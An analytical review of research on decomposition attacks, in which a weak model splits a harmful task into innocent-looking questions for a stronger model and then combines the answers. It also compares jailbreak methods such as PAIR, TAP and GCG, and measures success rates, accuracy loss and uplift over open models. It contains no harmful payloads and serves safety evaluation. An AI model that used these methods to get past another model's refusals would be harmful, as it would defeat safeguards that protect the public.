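Rounds should help most with things that are common knowledge in the field but unknown to the attacker, and less with whatever makes the task unusual. A general answer about brown sauces may list twenty ingredients, and the model still has to work out which of them are in this particular sauce. If few cooks use anchovies, the answer may leave them out. The model also needs some knowledge of the subject to judge which answers are bringing it closer to the goal.

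The evidence on how much it helps to ask questions in several rounds is weak, because neither the results of Glukhov and colleagues nor CKA-Agent's reported success rate shows what the later questions contributed. A useful comparison would have one decomposer write twelve questions all at once and another write twelve over several rounds, with the same target and composer.

### What happened when only the decomposer improved

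Brown and colleagues tested the decomposer's importance more directly. For their improved attack, they used only harmless questions to train the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to split questions better. They left the composer and the targets unchanged.

The score rose from 52.0% to 68.8% against o3, and from 52.8% to 65.6% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the attacker guesses whenever he hasn't obtained the answer, as in the earlier correction for luck, the attack on o3 solved 58% of the questions without guessing, up from 36%.

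Scores against the other targets changed much less. None rose by more than six points. The score against GPT-5 rose by about five, and the score against o3-mini fell slightly. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so only the gains against o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are clearly larger than chance would produce.

These two gains suggest that splitting a question is partly a general skill. The small model saw no dangerous material in this training and, according to Brown and colleagues, still lacked the knowledge to answer the biology questions. Yet it apparently split them into more useful questions.

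One of the harmless examples shows what this skill might consist of. In a reading exercise, the missing word describes students in a computer class, and the options are "quiet", "noisy", "happy" and "sad". An early fragment is the question of whether the word is more likely to describe how loud the students are or how they feel. A person can think of that question without knowing the answer to the exercise, and the reply makes two of the options less likely.

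The other targets improved less, possibly for different reasons. The attack had little left to gain on o3-mini, which answered most of the questions correctly without it, and better fragments can't extract an answer the target doesn't know. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have refused many of the better fragments, as they did in the plain attack.

But the improved attack also used more fragments, so the results don't isolate the effect of skill. In a separate test with Mixtral-8x22B as the attacker's model and GPT-4.1 as the target, accuracy rose with the number of fragments, although nobody had trained that decomposer to ask better questions. Some of the 16.8-point gain on o3 may therefore have come from asking more questions.

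Splitting a task into more pieces doesn't always help. Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents and found no common trend between the number of subtasks and how often the agents completed the task. They caution that tasks with more subtasks also differ in other ways. Still, an extra question about biology can supply missing information, whereas an extra step in an agent's task may only add another chance of failure.

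### What the control adds

Training might also have made the small model better at biology or at reasoning in general. The model could then have put hints into its fragments, which would have improved the attack even if the model used the target no better. Brown and colleagues checked this by replacing the strong target with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the same control that gave the baseline for guessing. Only the decomposer differs between the two rows.

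| Decomposer | 3 fragments | 6 fragments | 9 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 29.2% | 33.2% |
| Trained model | 29.6% | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The trained decomposer scored two points higher with three or six fragments and slightly lower with nine. With only 50 questions, differences that small could easily be chance. So the training did not noticeably help when a weak model answered the fragments, and the larger gains on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have depended on those targets' knowledge.

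Brown and colleagues conclude that the gains come from better decomposition. The control makes it unlikely that they come from a generally smarter model instead, but it can't show whether better questions or more questions produced them, since extra questions may also help only when the target is knowledgeable. The researchers would have to run both decomposers against the same strong target with the same number of questions to find out.

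### Do more capable attackers do better?

If splitting takes skill, a more capable attacker model should score higher against the same target. Brown and colleagues tried four much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. With six fragments per question, these attackers scored between 71% and 78% against GPT-5, compared with 45.3% for the plain attack with Qwen2.5-7B. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro they scored between 81% and 88%, only slightly above the small model's 79.3%.

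The difference on GPT-5 can't all be credited to better questions, because each large model served as both decomposer and composer, and some already knew much of the biology. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both by itself and with GPT-5's help. A composer that knows the answer can pick it even if the fragments were useless. Measuring the decomposer's contribution would require having the large model write the fragments and the small one combine the answers.

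The largest study of attacker capability covers only jailbreaks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models on 50 harmful requests. They removed the attacker models' refusals and measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The attackers' success rate rose almost linearly with their exam scores. It dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

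The study expresses this as a curve. If the attacker answers a share a of the exam correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

For a typical target, the predicted success rate p then follows from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

If the attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is 0 and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 40% on the exam and the target 80%, the gap is about −1.8 and the predicted success rate is 2%. By this curve, a small model on a laptop would have almost no chance of jailbreaking a much stronger target.

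The curve doesn't apply to decomposition attacks, because Panfilov and colleagues tested only jailbreaks: PAIR, Crescendo, and two others called TAP and PAP.

The same pattern might not hold for decomposition. Among the jailbreakers that Panfilov and colleagues tested, an attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science. They speculate that good jailbreakers rely on persuasion, though they note that a correlation doesn't establish this. A decomposer has nobody to persuade but needs to know what a task consists of, so knowledge of biology may well matter more for a biology task.

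In the jailbreak study, more capable targets were generally harder to attack. But in the experiment by Liao and colleagues, where the attacker's model stayed the same, larger targets within a model family tended to give the composer better material. A stronger target may therefore be more useful to someone with harmless-looking questions, provided that it answers them, even if it is harder to jailbreak.

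Panfilov and colleagues also point out that their curve could fail for a weak model trained specifically to attack, because its exam score wouldn't reflect the new skill. The trained Qwen2.5-7B may be an example. According to earlier work they cite, models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer ones. The Qwen decomposer was probably less prone to this problem, because it learned to split questions without practising on any of the targets it later attacked.

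### Tasks chosen because they can be split

A decomposer will look more skilful than it is if researchers test it only on tasks that split easily. Kothamasu and colleagues deliberately built DecompBench from such tasks, starting with outlines that already divided each attack into steps. They argue that older collections may contain tasks that don't split cleanly, because some parts still give away the aim.

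They also ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark built by spreading single-message tasks from earlier collections over several messages. The table compares results on the two benchmarks as percentages of tasks.

| Agent | Refused when split, DecompBench | Refused when split, MT-AgentRisk | Completed, whole → split, DecompBench | Completed, whole → split, MT-AgentRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
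| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | 24.4 | 0 → 68.3 | 32.6 → 48.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2 | 19.5 | 0 → 68.1 | 31.8 → 44.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.8 | 7.4 | 15.7 → 32.0 | 29.6 → 50.7 |

Agents refused the split tasks in MT-AgentRisk three to four times as often as those in DecompBench. For GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, splitting raised the completion rate by about 13 to 16 percentage points in MT-AgentRisk, compared with 68 in DecompBench. The increase was smaller partly because these agents already completed almost a third of the MT-AgentRisk tasks when they were whole.

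Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that DecompBench's subtasks look more innocent because they designed its tasks to be split. That may be right, but the two benchmarks also use different instructions for splitting tasks, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the difference comes from more suitable tasks or a better decomposer.

DecompBench used GPT-4o to split the requests and gave it a description of the workspace. GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, the model that stood in for a weak attacker. The completion rates therefore apply to an attacker with a fairly strong decomposer and inside knowledge. An attacker who used Llama-3.1-8B to split the requests would probably leave more gaps.

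Sun and colleagues select even more strictly, keeping a task only if the attacker's local model can split it into requests that the service answers and whose answers combine into a working result. Of the 491 synthetic programming tasks they screened, 262 (53%) qualified. The main experiment used 91 of those, because they also needed enough harmless requests for the same pieces of code.

With no defence in place, the attack succeeds on all 91 tasks because the researchers had already discarded every task on which it failed. This selection makes sense for a study of defences, which needs attacks that would otherwise work, but it means the 100% success rate can't be used to estimate how often attackers would succeed on tasks they chose themselves.

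Each of the 491 tasks came with a list of two to six required outputs, and the local model wrote one request for each. The model didn't have to work out how to divide the task, so even the 53% isn't an estimate of how many harmful tasks an attacker could split. The model produced a plan in the right format for every task, but about 14% of the 2,149 requests failed to produce working code, either because the target made a mistake or because the request left something out.

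To estimate the share of harmful tasks that can be split, researchers would have to collect tasks without regard to how well they split, give them all to the same decomposer, and count the failures. Brown and colleagues come closest, because they filtered their biology questions for refusal and difficulty but not for how easily they could be split. Their success rates on the stricter targets are much lower, even though each question came with four possible answers that the decomposer could ask about.

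## What is lost when the answers are combined

Even when a decomposer asks all the right questions and gets an answer to each, the combined result can still fail. The target might have done better if it had answered the whole task at once. Splitting loss is this drop in answer quality from dividing a task and recombining the parts.

### Where the loss comes from

If the restaurant had never banned the recipe, the assistant's answer would describe one particular sauce from start to finish. The customer's small model works from separate answers instead, and it can go wrong in five ways:

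- A part is missing. The assistant refuses the question about molasses, and nothing else in the answers makes the sauce sweet.
- A part is wrong. The assistant gives a burning temperature for sugar that is 30 degrees too high, and the caramel turns bitter.
- Two parts assume different conditions. The amount of vinegar is right for a cup of sugar, and the amount of chipotle is right for a litre of finished sauce.
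- The order and the interactions get lost. One answer gives a sensible amount of salt and another a sensible amount of anchovy paste, but anchovies are salty, so a sauce with both is inedible.
- The composer doesn't notice a mistake. The assistant writes "cups" of salt where "teaspoons" would be right. Any cook would catch this, but the small model copies it into the recipe.

A careful decomposer can prevent some of this by adding the conditions to each question, such as "for one litre of sauce". But more detailed questions reveal more of the aim.

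The composer's weakness makes every other problem worse. A composer with knowledge of cooking could fill in the missing sweetener, convert the quantities and correct the temperature, but an attacker who had one would need the target less.

### A model with five parts

Suppose a task has five necessary parts. The target answers each question with probability 0.95, and each answer it gives is correct with probability 0.9. When all five answers are correct, the composer turns them into a working result 90% of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability

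(0.95 × 0.9)⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.41.

No single step has less than a 90% chance of going well, yet the attack fails more often than it works.

Whether 41% is a loss depends on how often the target would succeed if asked directly. If it would get the whole task right 80% of the time, splitting cuts the success rate roughly in half. If it would refuse the whole task every time, splitting raises the success rate from zero, a gain of 41 percentage points.

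The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the attacker needs every part, and that he asks each question once. Real attacks depart from all three. The table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that any second try has the same odds as the first.

| Change to the model | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Ten parts instead of five | 19% |
| Attacker asks once more after a refusal | 52% |
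| Attacker can test each answer, and asks once more after a refusal or a wrong answer | 81% |
| Any four of the five parts are enough | 76% |
| The five parts always succeed or fail together | 77% |

Failures probably cluster in practice. A target that refuses one question about a dangerous subject is likely to refuse the next, and a target that misunderstands the subject will get several answers wrong. Fewer attacks fail when failures cluster, but each failed attack has more missing or wrong answers.

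Splitting loss depends heavily on whether the attacker can test the answers. He can always recognise a refusal, but he often can't recognise a wrong answer. Someone assembling a program can run each piece and ask again if it crashes, while someone working on a biology task might need a laboratory to check an answer. Splitting loss should therefore be smaller in programming than in subjects where mistakes stay hidden until the end.

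In this model, splitting more finely also means that each answer has to be more reliable. If the decomposer divides each of the five parts into two, each half has to succeed 92.5% of the time, up from 85.5% for a whole part, to keep the overall chance of success the same. Smaller questions are often easier to answer, so this may be possible, but it isn't guaranteed.

### When the answers arrive but the program doesn't work

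The invented probabilities are close to real ones from programming. Sun and colleagues sent the service one request for each part of 491 tasks, with no retries, and ran the code it returned.

| Stage | Passed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid code | 2,038 | 2,149 | 94.8% |
| The answer passes the tests for its part | 1,845 | 2,149 | 85.9% |
| The whole task works | 262 | 491 | 53.4% |

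With no safeguard, all 491 tasks would count as successes in the "abstract" sense, in which receiving the pieces is enough. Only 262, just over half, succeeded in the "realized" sense, which requires a working program.

Faulty parts could explain nearly all of those failures. The tasks had 4.4 parts on average, so if the parts failed independently, every part would work in about 51% of tasks. The share of tasks that worked as a whole was slightly higher. Joining the parts therefore seems to have caused few additional failures, although Sun and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed only at that stage.

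The tasks were unusually easy to join because their lists of required outputs specified in advance how the parts should fit together. The customer with the sauce has no such list. Without one, conflicting conditions and lost interactions should do more damage.

The same study contains a hint that rewording a request can make its answer worse. To create harmless requests for the same pieces of code, the researchers had models rewrite 1,152 requests in other languages and settings. All of the original requests had led to working code, but only 59% of the answers to the rewritten versions passed the same tests, perhaps because some versions left out a detail that the code needed. The researchers varied the wording far more than an attacker would have to, but an attacker who rewords his questions to hide his aim may still get more wrong answers.

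The paper's main results leave these losses out, because they cover only tasks that had already worked once from start to finish.

### Splitting a question the target would answer

The clearest evidence that splitting can lower accuracy comes from Brown and colleagues, who used the same attacker model (Mixtral-8x22B) and target (GPT-4.1) on two sets of questions. Splitting lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers when asked directly. On the researchers' own set of refused questions, accuracy rose as the number of fragments increased.

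This comparison also helps explain why the attack succeeds. Working in steps can itself improve a language model's answers, and the attack has several steps. One model plans the fragments, another answers them, and the first reasons over the answers. The attack might therefore work partly because two models spend longer on the problem, regardless of the target's knowledge.

If that were the main reason, splitting should have helped on WMDP too, but it made the results worse. The gain on the refused questions therefore probably comes from the target's knowledge, which a direct query can't reach because the target refuses to answer. The control in which Qwen2.5-7B answered its own fragments supports this, because the same steps without a strong model barely beat guessing.

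The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty as well as in refusal. A model that already gets most WMDP questions right has little to gain from extra computation, and splitting up the questions can only add confusion. The refused questions are harder, so extra steps might help more with them.

The paper compares the split attack with a baseline in which GPT-4.1 gives no answer. But GPT-4.1 must have answered every question earlier, because it was one of the three models that had to agree on an answer before a question entered the set. The researchers may have assumed a refusal for this comparison. If GPT-4.1 would answer these questions correctly when asked directly, any split score below 100% is a loss caused by splitting.

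A better test would use one set of questions and two versions of the same target, one that refuses and one that doesn't. Brown and colleagues came close to this with Llama-3.1-8B and their 126 easier biology questions. They trained a copy of the model not to refuse and asked it the whole questions. This copy scored higher than every attack, including plain decomposition, which scored 84%. So plain decomposition did lose some points, but at most 16, because no score can exceed 100%.

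The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest a loss of similar size. Plain decomposition scored about nine points below the best jailbreaks, which put the whole question into one prompt. Gemini answered most of these questions anyway, so refusals can't explain much of the difference. The gap almost disappeared when a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, split the questions and combined the answers. The small composer may therefore have caused much of the loss, although the larger one also had more biology knowledge.

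### How much jailbreaks lose

An attacker who sends the whole question with a jailbreak avoids splitting loss, but the jailbreak itself can damage the answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models treat harmless questions as forbidden. They used harmless questions because they needed known answers and a version of the model that would answer freely, which is hard to arrange with dangerous questions.

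They did this in three ways. For some tests, they used the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, to tell the model not to answer questions on a topic such as mathematics. For others, they trained the model to refuse the topic. They also had GPT-4o reword arithmetic problems to involve things like bombs, which triggered a model's existing safety training without changing the answer. To check that the rewording hadn't made a problem harder, they reworded it again with harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept the problem only if the model could solve that version.

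The models then refused most of the questions. With the system prompt, Llama-3.1-70B refused 99.6% of the grade-school maths problems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded ones.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards.

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions the model answered, so a jailbreak that often fails isn't penalised twice. If a model normally solves 90% of problems and a jailbroken version solves 45% of the problems it answers, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

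Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely, even among those that got past the safeguards about equally often. PAIR reduced accuracy on the maths problems by more than 90%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions, reduced it very little. Since the model stayed almost as accurate under some jailbreaks, making it refuse can't have removed much of its ability, so the large losses must come from the jailbreaks themselves.

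The methods that reduce answer quality the most also change the prompt the most. PAIR surrounds a question with invented stories, role play and emotional appeals, and may alter the question itself. TAP, a similar attack, also caused a large loss, even though its attacker model was instructed to preserve the question's core information. The added text alone may therefore be enough to make the answers worse. A decomposer rewrites the question more thoroughly than any of these methods, so a similar loss would not be surprising.

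Earlier work had also suggested that jailbreaks can make models perform worse. In 2024, the StrongREJECT project tested jailbreaks on models deliberately left without safety training, so that refusals couldn't affect the result. According to Nikolić and colleagues, this test still relied on a language model as judge. The project also applied jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and found that models got fewer right. By contrast, the AgentHarm benchmark found little loss in performance when jailbroken agents carried out tasks, but it tried only one jailbreak.

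The loss of up to 92% from jailbreaks and the loss of at most 16 points from splitting aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of the original accuracy, counts only answered questions, and comes from maths problems where a guess is almost never right. The second includes every fragment that the target refused and comes from four-option biology questions, where guessing gets 25% right. If a model normally got 80% of such questions right, a jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would remove only 69% of its accuracy.

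One comparison, the Llama-3.1-8B test, used the same questions for both methods. Decomposition did far better than GCG, a jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string of characters to the prompt. Brown and colleagues say GCG often led to meaningless or wrong answers because of a large jailbreak tax. But refusals also count as failures in GCG's score, so the tax may explain only part of the gap.

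The eight jailbreaks don't include decomposition, but a similar design could measure how much accuracy is lost by splitting, without using any dangerous material. Researchers could have a small model split the reworded maths problems for a target model that refuses them whole, then compare the resulting accuracy with the target's normal accuracy. They would also have to test rewording each problem without splitting it, since the small model could get past the refusal just by removing the mention of bombs.

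### What partial refusals leave for the composer

The five-part model treats each question as either answered or not, but a target can also answer in part. For example, the assistant might refuse to tell the customer how much molasses goes in the house sauce but still explain the method cooks use to balance sweetness against acid.

Figures from Liao and colleagues show how often this might happen. They asked five questions for each harmful aim, and GPT-5.2 partially refused about one of the five on average. If refusals were independent, GPT-5.2 would give the composer at least some useful material on all five questions for about 91% of aims, compared with 56% for DeepSeek-Chat. But GPT-5.2 would fully answer all five for only 31% of aims, compared with 42% for DeepSeek-Chat.

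The texts based on GPT-5.2's answers got the highest average grade of all eight targets. If a composer needed five complete answers, DeepSeek-Chat should have been the more useful target. Partial answers may therefore have been good enough, unless GPT-5.2's complete answers were better.

The grades are poor evidence of how much is lost by splitting a request, because they don't measure correctness. A confidently worded recipe with exact quantities would get full marks even if it left out the anchovies, added the salt twice and gave the steps in the wrong order.

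Such high grades look suspicious given the conditions of the experiment. The researchers asked the targets to keep each answer to one to three sentences, so the composer had at most about 15 sentences to work with, even for aims as complicated as producing a pathogen. They told the composer to use only those answers, leave contradictions between them unresolved, and state when the material was insufficient. A composer that followed these instructions should have produced many texts with visible gaps. Yet the average grade for Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, was 0.85. Either a few sentences were enough for most aims, or the composer added material, or the judges overlooked what was missing. The third explanation seems likely for at least the more technical aims.

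Liao and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts calibrated the grades. They also have no grade for a direct answer, so they can't measure any loss from splitting the request.

### What the theoretical limit covers

The formula that Liao and colleagues use to link risk to model quality might seem to put a limit on splitting loss. It limits how far R, the attack's real risk, can be from R*, the risk with an ideal target. The proof has four steps:

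1. The excess loss Δ equals the average divergence between the ideal model's answers and the real model's answers. Divergence here is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
2. If the target answers k questions independently, the divergences add up to kΔ.
3. The composer can't increase the divergence, because it treats both sets of answers in the same way.
4. By a result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can then differ by at most √(kΔ/2).

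With five questions and a Δ of 0.01, the limit is 0.16, so if R* is 0.5, the real risk lies between 0.34 and 0.66. If Δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.5, and with the same R* the real risk can be anything from 0 to 1.

The formula doesn't measure splitting loss because, as the third step shows, both sides of the comparison use the same questions and the same composer. If the decomposer never asks about anchovies, or the composer always gets the order wrong, R* is already low. If the composer ruined every sauce, R and R* would both be 0 and the formula would still hold. It limits only the difference between R and R* that comes from the target being less than ideal.

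Refusals loosen the limit further. The ideal model reproduces patterns in the training data, so if those data contain almost no refusals, a model trained to refuse departs from the ideal by design. A model that refuses a share r of the questions then has a Δ of at least −ln(1 − r). GPT-5.2 refused 21% of the questions in whole or in part, so its Δ would be at least 0.24, and the limit for five questions would be at least 0.77. The formula therefore rules out very little for a target with working safety training.

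The second step fails for attackers who ask in rounds, because the proof assumes that the attacker chooses all his questions before he receives any answers. A customer who hears about anchovies and then asks how much to use has based one question on an earlier answer. A wrong first answer can then misdirect all the later questions, while a good one can make up for a gap in the original plan.

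## Whether the attacker gains anything

An attack can get past every refusal and still leave the attacker no better off, as with the professional chef who could have worked out the sauce from one tasting. To measure the attacker's gain, researchers have to estimate how well he would have done without the target, and the result depends heavily on what they assume he would have used instead.

### Compared with what?

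Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the target's help, and r_weak is the share his own weak model completes when he asks it directly.

Suppose 45% of customers who split their questions end up with a sauce that passes the taste test. The table shows how much the restaurant's assistant adds, given different invented success rates for people who never contact the restaurant.

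| What the customer uses instead | Success without the assistant | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|
| A guess | 5% | 40 |
| The small model on his laptop | 20% | 25 |
| A web search | 35% | 10 |
| The best model he can download | 40% | 5 |
| A professional chef | 90% | −45 |

Researchers need to correct for guessing whenever luck can produce a right answer. Comparing the attack with the small model working alone helps show what the target model contributed. But a developer who wants to know whether refusals achieve anything should care more about comparisons with web searches and downloadable models, because a determined attacker would try those next. A comparison with a human expert shows how far the attack is from replacing real expertise.

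A customer who can both search the web and download the best open model gains at most five points from this attack. But he could also use the better model to write the fragments and combine the answers, which might raise the 45%.

Success rates don't measure the time or money an attacker spends. Someone who could succeed in a month alone or in a day with the target model has an uplift of zero by the formula, even though the model saves him weeks of work.

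According to Brown and colleagues, an attacker can solve most tasks in existing safety benchmarks by searching the internet or asking an open model that doesn't refuse. Getting a strong model to do those tasks may reveal a weakness in its safeguards, but it gives the attacker little he couldn't get elsewhere.

### The first experiments with pairs of models

In June 2024, Jones and colleagues tested whether a strong model and a weak one could together complete tasks that neither could complete alone. The strong model handled the hard but harmless parts of a task, and the weak model handled the easy but harmful ones.

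One experiment used 300 tasks, each to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then added it. For comparison, the researchers asked single models for the flawed program outright. They also had single models do the job in two steps, which separates the benefit of splitting the task from the benefit of using a second model. The table gives the percentage success rates for three of the weak models.

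| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B combined with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, scored 43% at producing flawed code, while neither model got above about 3% alone. On its own, Claude refused every request for flawed code and scored 0%. Llama refused only 3% of requests when it worked alone in the two-step version, so refusals can't explain its low score there.

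But an attacker who could download Llama 2 70B could also download Mixtral, which scored 25.3% on its own. The best pair in the experiment beat that by about 24 points, which is still a large gain but well below the 39 points that Llama gained. Mixtral gained only six points from Claude 3 Opus, which could be chance, and nothing from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

Splitting the task without a second model made both Mistral 7B and Mixtral perform worse. The gains in this experiment therefore came from Claude's better code, not from splitting the task.

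Another experiment used 130 requests for hacking scripts. This time the weak model, Mixtral, proposed three related harmless programs, Claude 3 Opus wrote them, and Mixtral used them as examples. Mixtral alone succeeded on 10.8% of the requests (14 scripts), or 8.5% when it wrote the example programs itself. With Claude's examples, it succeeded on 21.5% (28 scripts).

The results were different when the task was to write tweets that would make a simulated Twitter user think less of a politician. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time when given the task in one request, and 68.0% when it first solved some related harmless tasks itself. Having Claude 3 Opus solve those tasks raised the rate only to 71.7%, so most of the improvement came from the extra steps. If the researchers hadn't tested Mistral alone with the extra steps, they might have credited the improvement to Claude. When the tweets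 had to work on two users at once, the extra steps and Claude each added about eight points.

These experiments were largely synthetic. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether the code would work. Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to judge the code without a language model's help. They argue that GPT-4's mistakes should affect single models and pairs of models equally. But if GPT-4 favours code that looks professional, its mistakes may help the pairs, which started from code written by Claude.

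Combining models also helped in an experiment with explicit images, where the researchers judged the results themselves instead of relying on GPT-4. They labelled each image without knowing which model had produced it. The image generator DALL-E 3 made a harmless picture, and the weaker Stable Diffusion edited it. The pair succeeded on 14% to 54% of requests, depending on the type of scene, while neither model alone exceeded 12%.

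Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose as either model improved, and they expect the risk to grow with future models. But a better weak model also does better alone, so the attacker can succeed more often while gaining less from the strong model. In the code experiment, Mixtral scored highest alone and gained less from Claude 3 Opus than Llama 2 70B or Mistral 7B did.

Brown and colleagues add that newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks in the 2024 paper. But in 2024 Claude 3 Opus did refuse nearly all of the tasks, so the experiment tested a real barrier.

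### What GPT-5 added

Plain decomposition raised GPT-5's score on Brown and colleagues' biology questions from 1.3% to 45.3%. That increase measures refusals avoided rather than uplift, because without GPT-5 the attacker could still guess or use another model. The table compares the 45.3% with the scores from those alternatives.

| What the attacker does without GPT-5 | Score | Difference in points |
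|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25% | +20 |
| Has Qwen2.5-7B answer its own fragments | 27.6% to 33.2% | +12 to +18 |
| Asks Qwen2.5-72B directly | 68% | −23 |
| Asks Qwen3-235B directly | 73% | −28 |

The fairest estimate of GPT-5's own contribution is the gain of 12 to 18 points over the small model, which is only six to nine questions out of 50. If the questions are a sample from a larger set, each score has a standard error of about seven points, so the gain on other questions could be much smaller or larger.

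The last two rows show that someone who runs Qwen2.5-7B and splits questions for GPT-5 does much worse than someone who downloads a larger Qwen model and asks it directly. Even the improved attack, at 50.6%, falls well short. The larger models need more computing power than an ordinary laptop has, but a serious attacker could presumably rent it.

How the researchers selected the questions affects both sides of this comparison. Because they used Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B to filter the questions for difficulty, those two models were bound to have a low baseline. Another model of similar size might answer some of the questions correctly on its own, and an attacker who used it would gain less from GPT-5.

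Two of the three models that had to agree on each answer, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open, so every question in the set was one that two open models could answer. The filter removed the questions that only a closed model can answer, which would best show an advantage over open models. Qwen3-235B scored 73% rather than 100% in the later test, perhaps because the researchers used a different version for filtering or because its answers vary between runs.

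The benchmark can therefore show that a strong model helps someone who has only a weak one, but not how much it would help a user of the best open model answer questions that the open model can't.

### Attackers with better models of their own

The table compares how the four larger open models that Brown and colleagues tried as attackers scored alone and with the attack. Scores are percentages and gains are percentage points.

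| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Gain | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34 | 71 | 37 | 81 | 47 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 26 | 83 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 10 | 88 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 85 | 12 |

The better a model did alone, the less it gained from either target. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5, with a margin of error of six points. Brown and colleagues describe the gains as generally more modest than for the small model "but still significant", which fits most of the table but not Qwen3-235B's result with GPT-5.

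The largest gain in the table, 37 points for Llama-3.1-405B, is the hardest to interpret. Llama scored only 34% alone, which the researchers attribute partly to its refusals. But they also assume that an attacker can remove an open model's refusals with a modest amount of further training, so the right baseline is a version of Llama that doesn't refuse, which they didn't test. If that version had scored 68%, as Qwen2.5-72B did, GPT-5 would have added only three points. The same objection applies to Kimi K2, which also refused some questions.

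Some of Llama's improvement may not depend on GPT-5. As composer, Llama received the original question again, along with a list of related questions and answers, and it evidently refused less often. A list of answers that Llama had written itself might have had a similar effect.

The researchers did not run that control for any of the four models. It would be useful to know how Qwen2.5-72B does with its own fragments, because extra steps alone accounted for most of the improvement in the experiment with tweets. On the other hand, a determined attacker might gain more, because the researchers spent less time tuning the attack for these models and didn't train any of them to split questions.

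Gemini 2.5 Pro helped every model, including Qwen3-235B. But Gemini answers most of the original questions when asked directly, so these gains are better evidence for using a second strong model than for splitting questions.

### If open models catch up

Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trail closed ones by at least six months. If the lag is exactly six months, attackers can't get a closed model's new dangerous ability from an open model until six months later. After that, a decomposition attack on the closed model may still succeed, but it gives no uplift over the best open model. The closed model's safeguards would therefore delay attackers by up to six months, or up to three if the lag shrinks to three.

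In the 2026 agent tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, completed more of the split tasks than the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. An attacker who already had the fragments could have gained about 15 points over GLM-5.3 by using either of two older closed models, GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results reflect both how capable each model is and how often it refuses, so they don't mean that GLM-5.3 is the more capable model. But an attacker can't use a model's abilities on requests it refuses. He could also train GLM-5.3 not to refuse, which should raise its score. That version would be a far harder baseline to beat than the modified Llama-3.1-8B in the study's check.

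Brown and colleagues anticipate this problem and argue that their approach would remain useful even if open models became as good as closed ones. One reason is that a weak model can stand in for a person without much expertise. If so, the 12 to 18 points from GPT-5 are a rough guess at what a novice would gain. But the researchers call weak models imperfect substitutes. A novice may be worse at biology than Qwen2.5-7B but can search the web, ask a friend and notice when an experiment has failed.

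They also point out that a provider may run a model faster or connect it to better tools. An attacker whose own computer produces one word fragment per second would get a hundred times as much work per hour from a service that produces a hundred per second, even if both ran the same model. However, the attacker could rent fast hardware for the open model, so the advantage may mostly be lower cost. A test that counts right answers with no time limit can't detect a difference in speed.

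Finally, the two models may have different strengths. The open one might have more knowledge, while the closed one reasons more reliably over a long task, so the closed model doesn't have to be better at everything to be useful to an attacker. For example, in the hacking experiment by Jones and colleagues, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku each solved at most 10.8% of the 130 tasks alone, but Mixtral solved 17.7% with Haiku's help. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance.

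### From multiple choice to real ability

Even a large gain on multiple-choice questions would be weak evidence that someone could carry out a dangerous project. In a real project, the attacker has no list of answers to choose from, and must also obtain materials, do the work and recognise his mistakes.

Suppose a project required ten such choices, all of them correct, with no sign of an error until the end. If help from a strong model raised the attacker's accuracy on each choice from 30% to 45%, his chance of getting all ten right would rise from about 1 in 170,000 to about 1 in 2,900. That is almost a sixtyfold increase, but he would still almost certainly fail.

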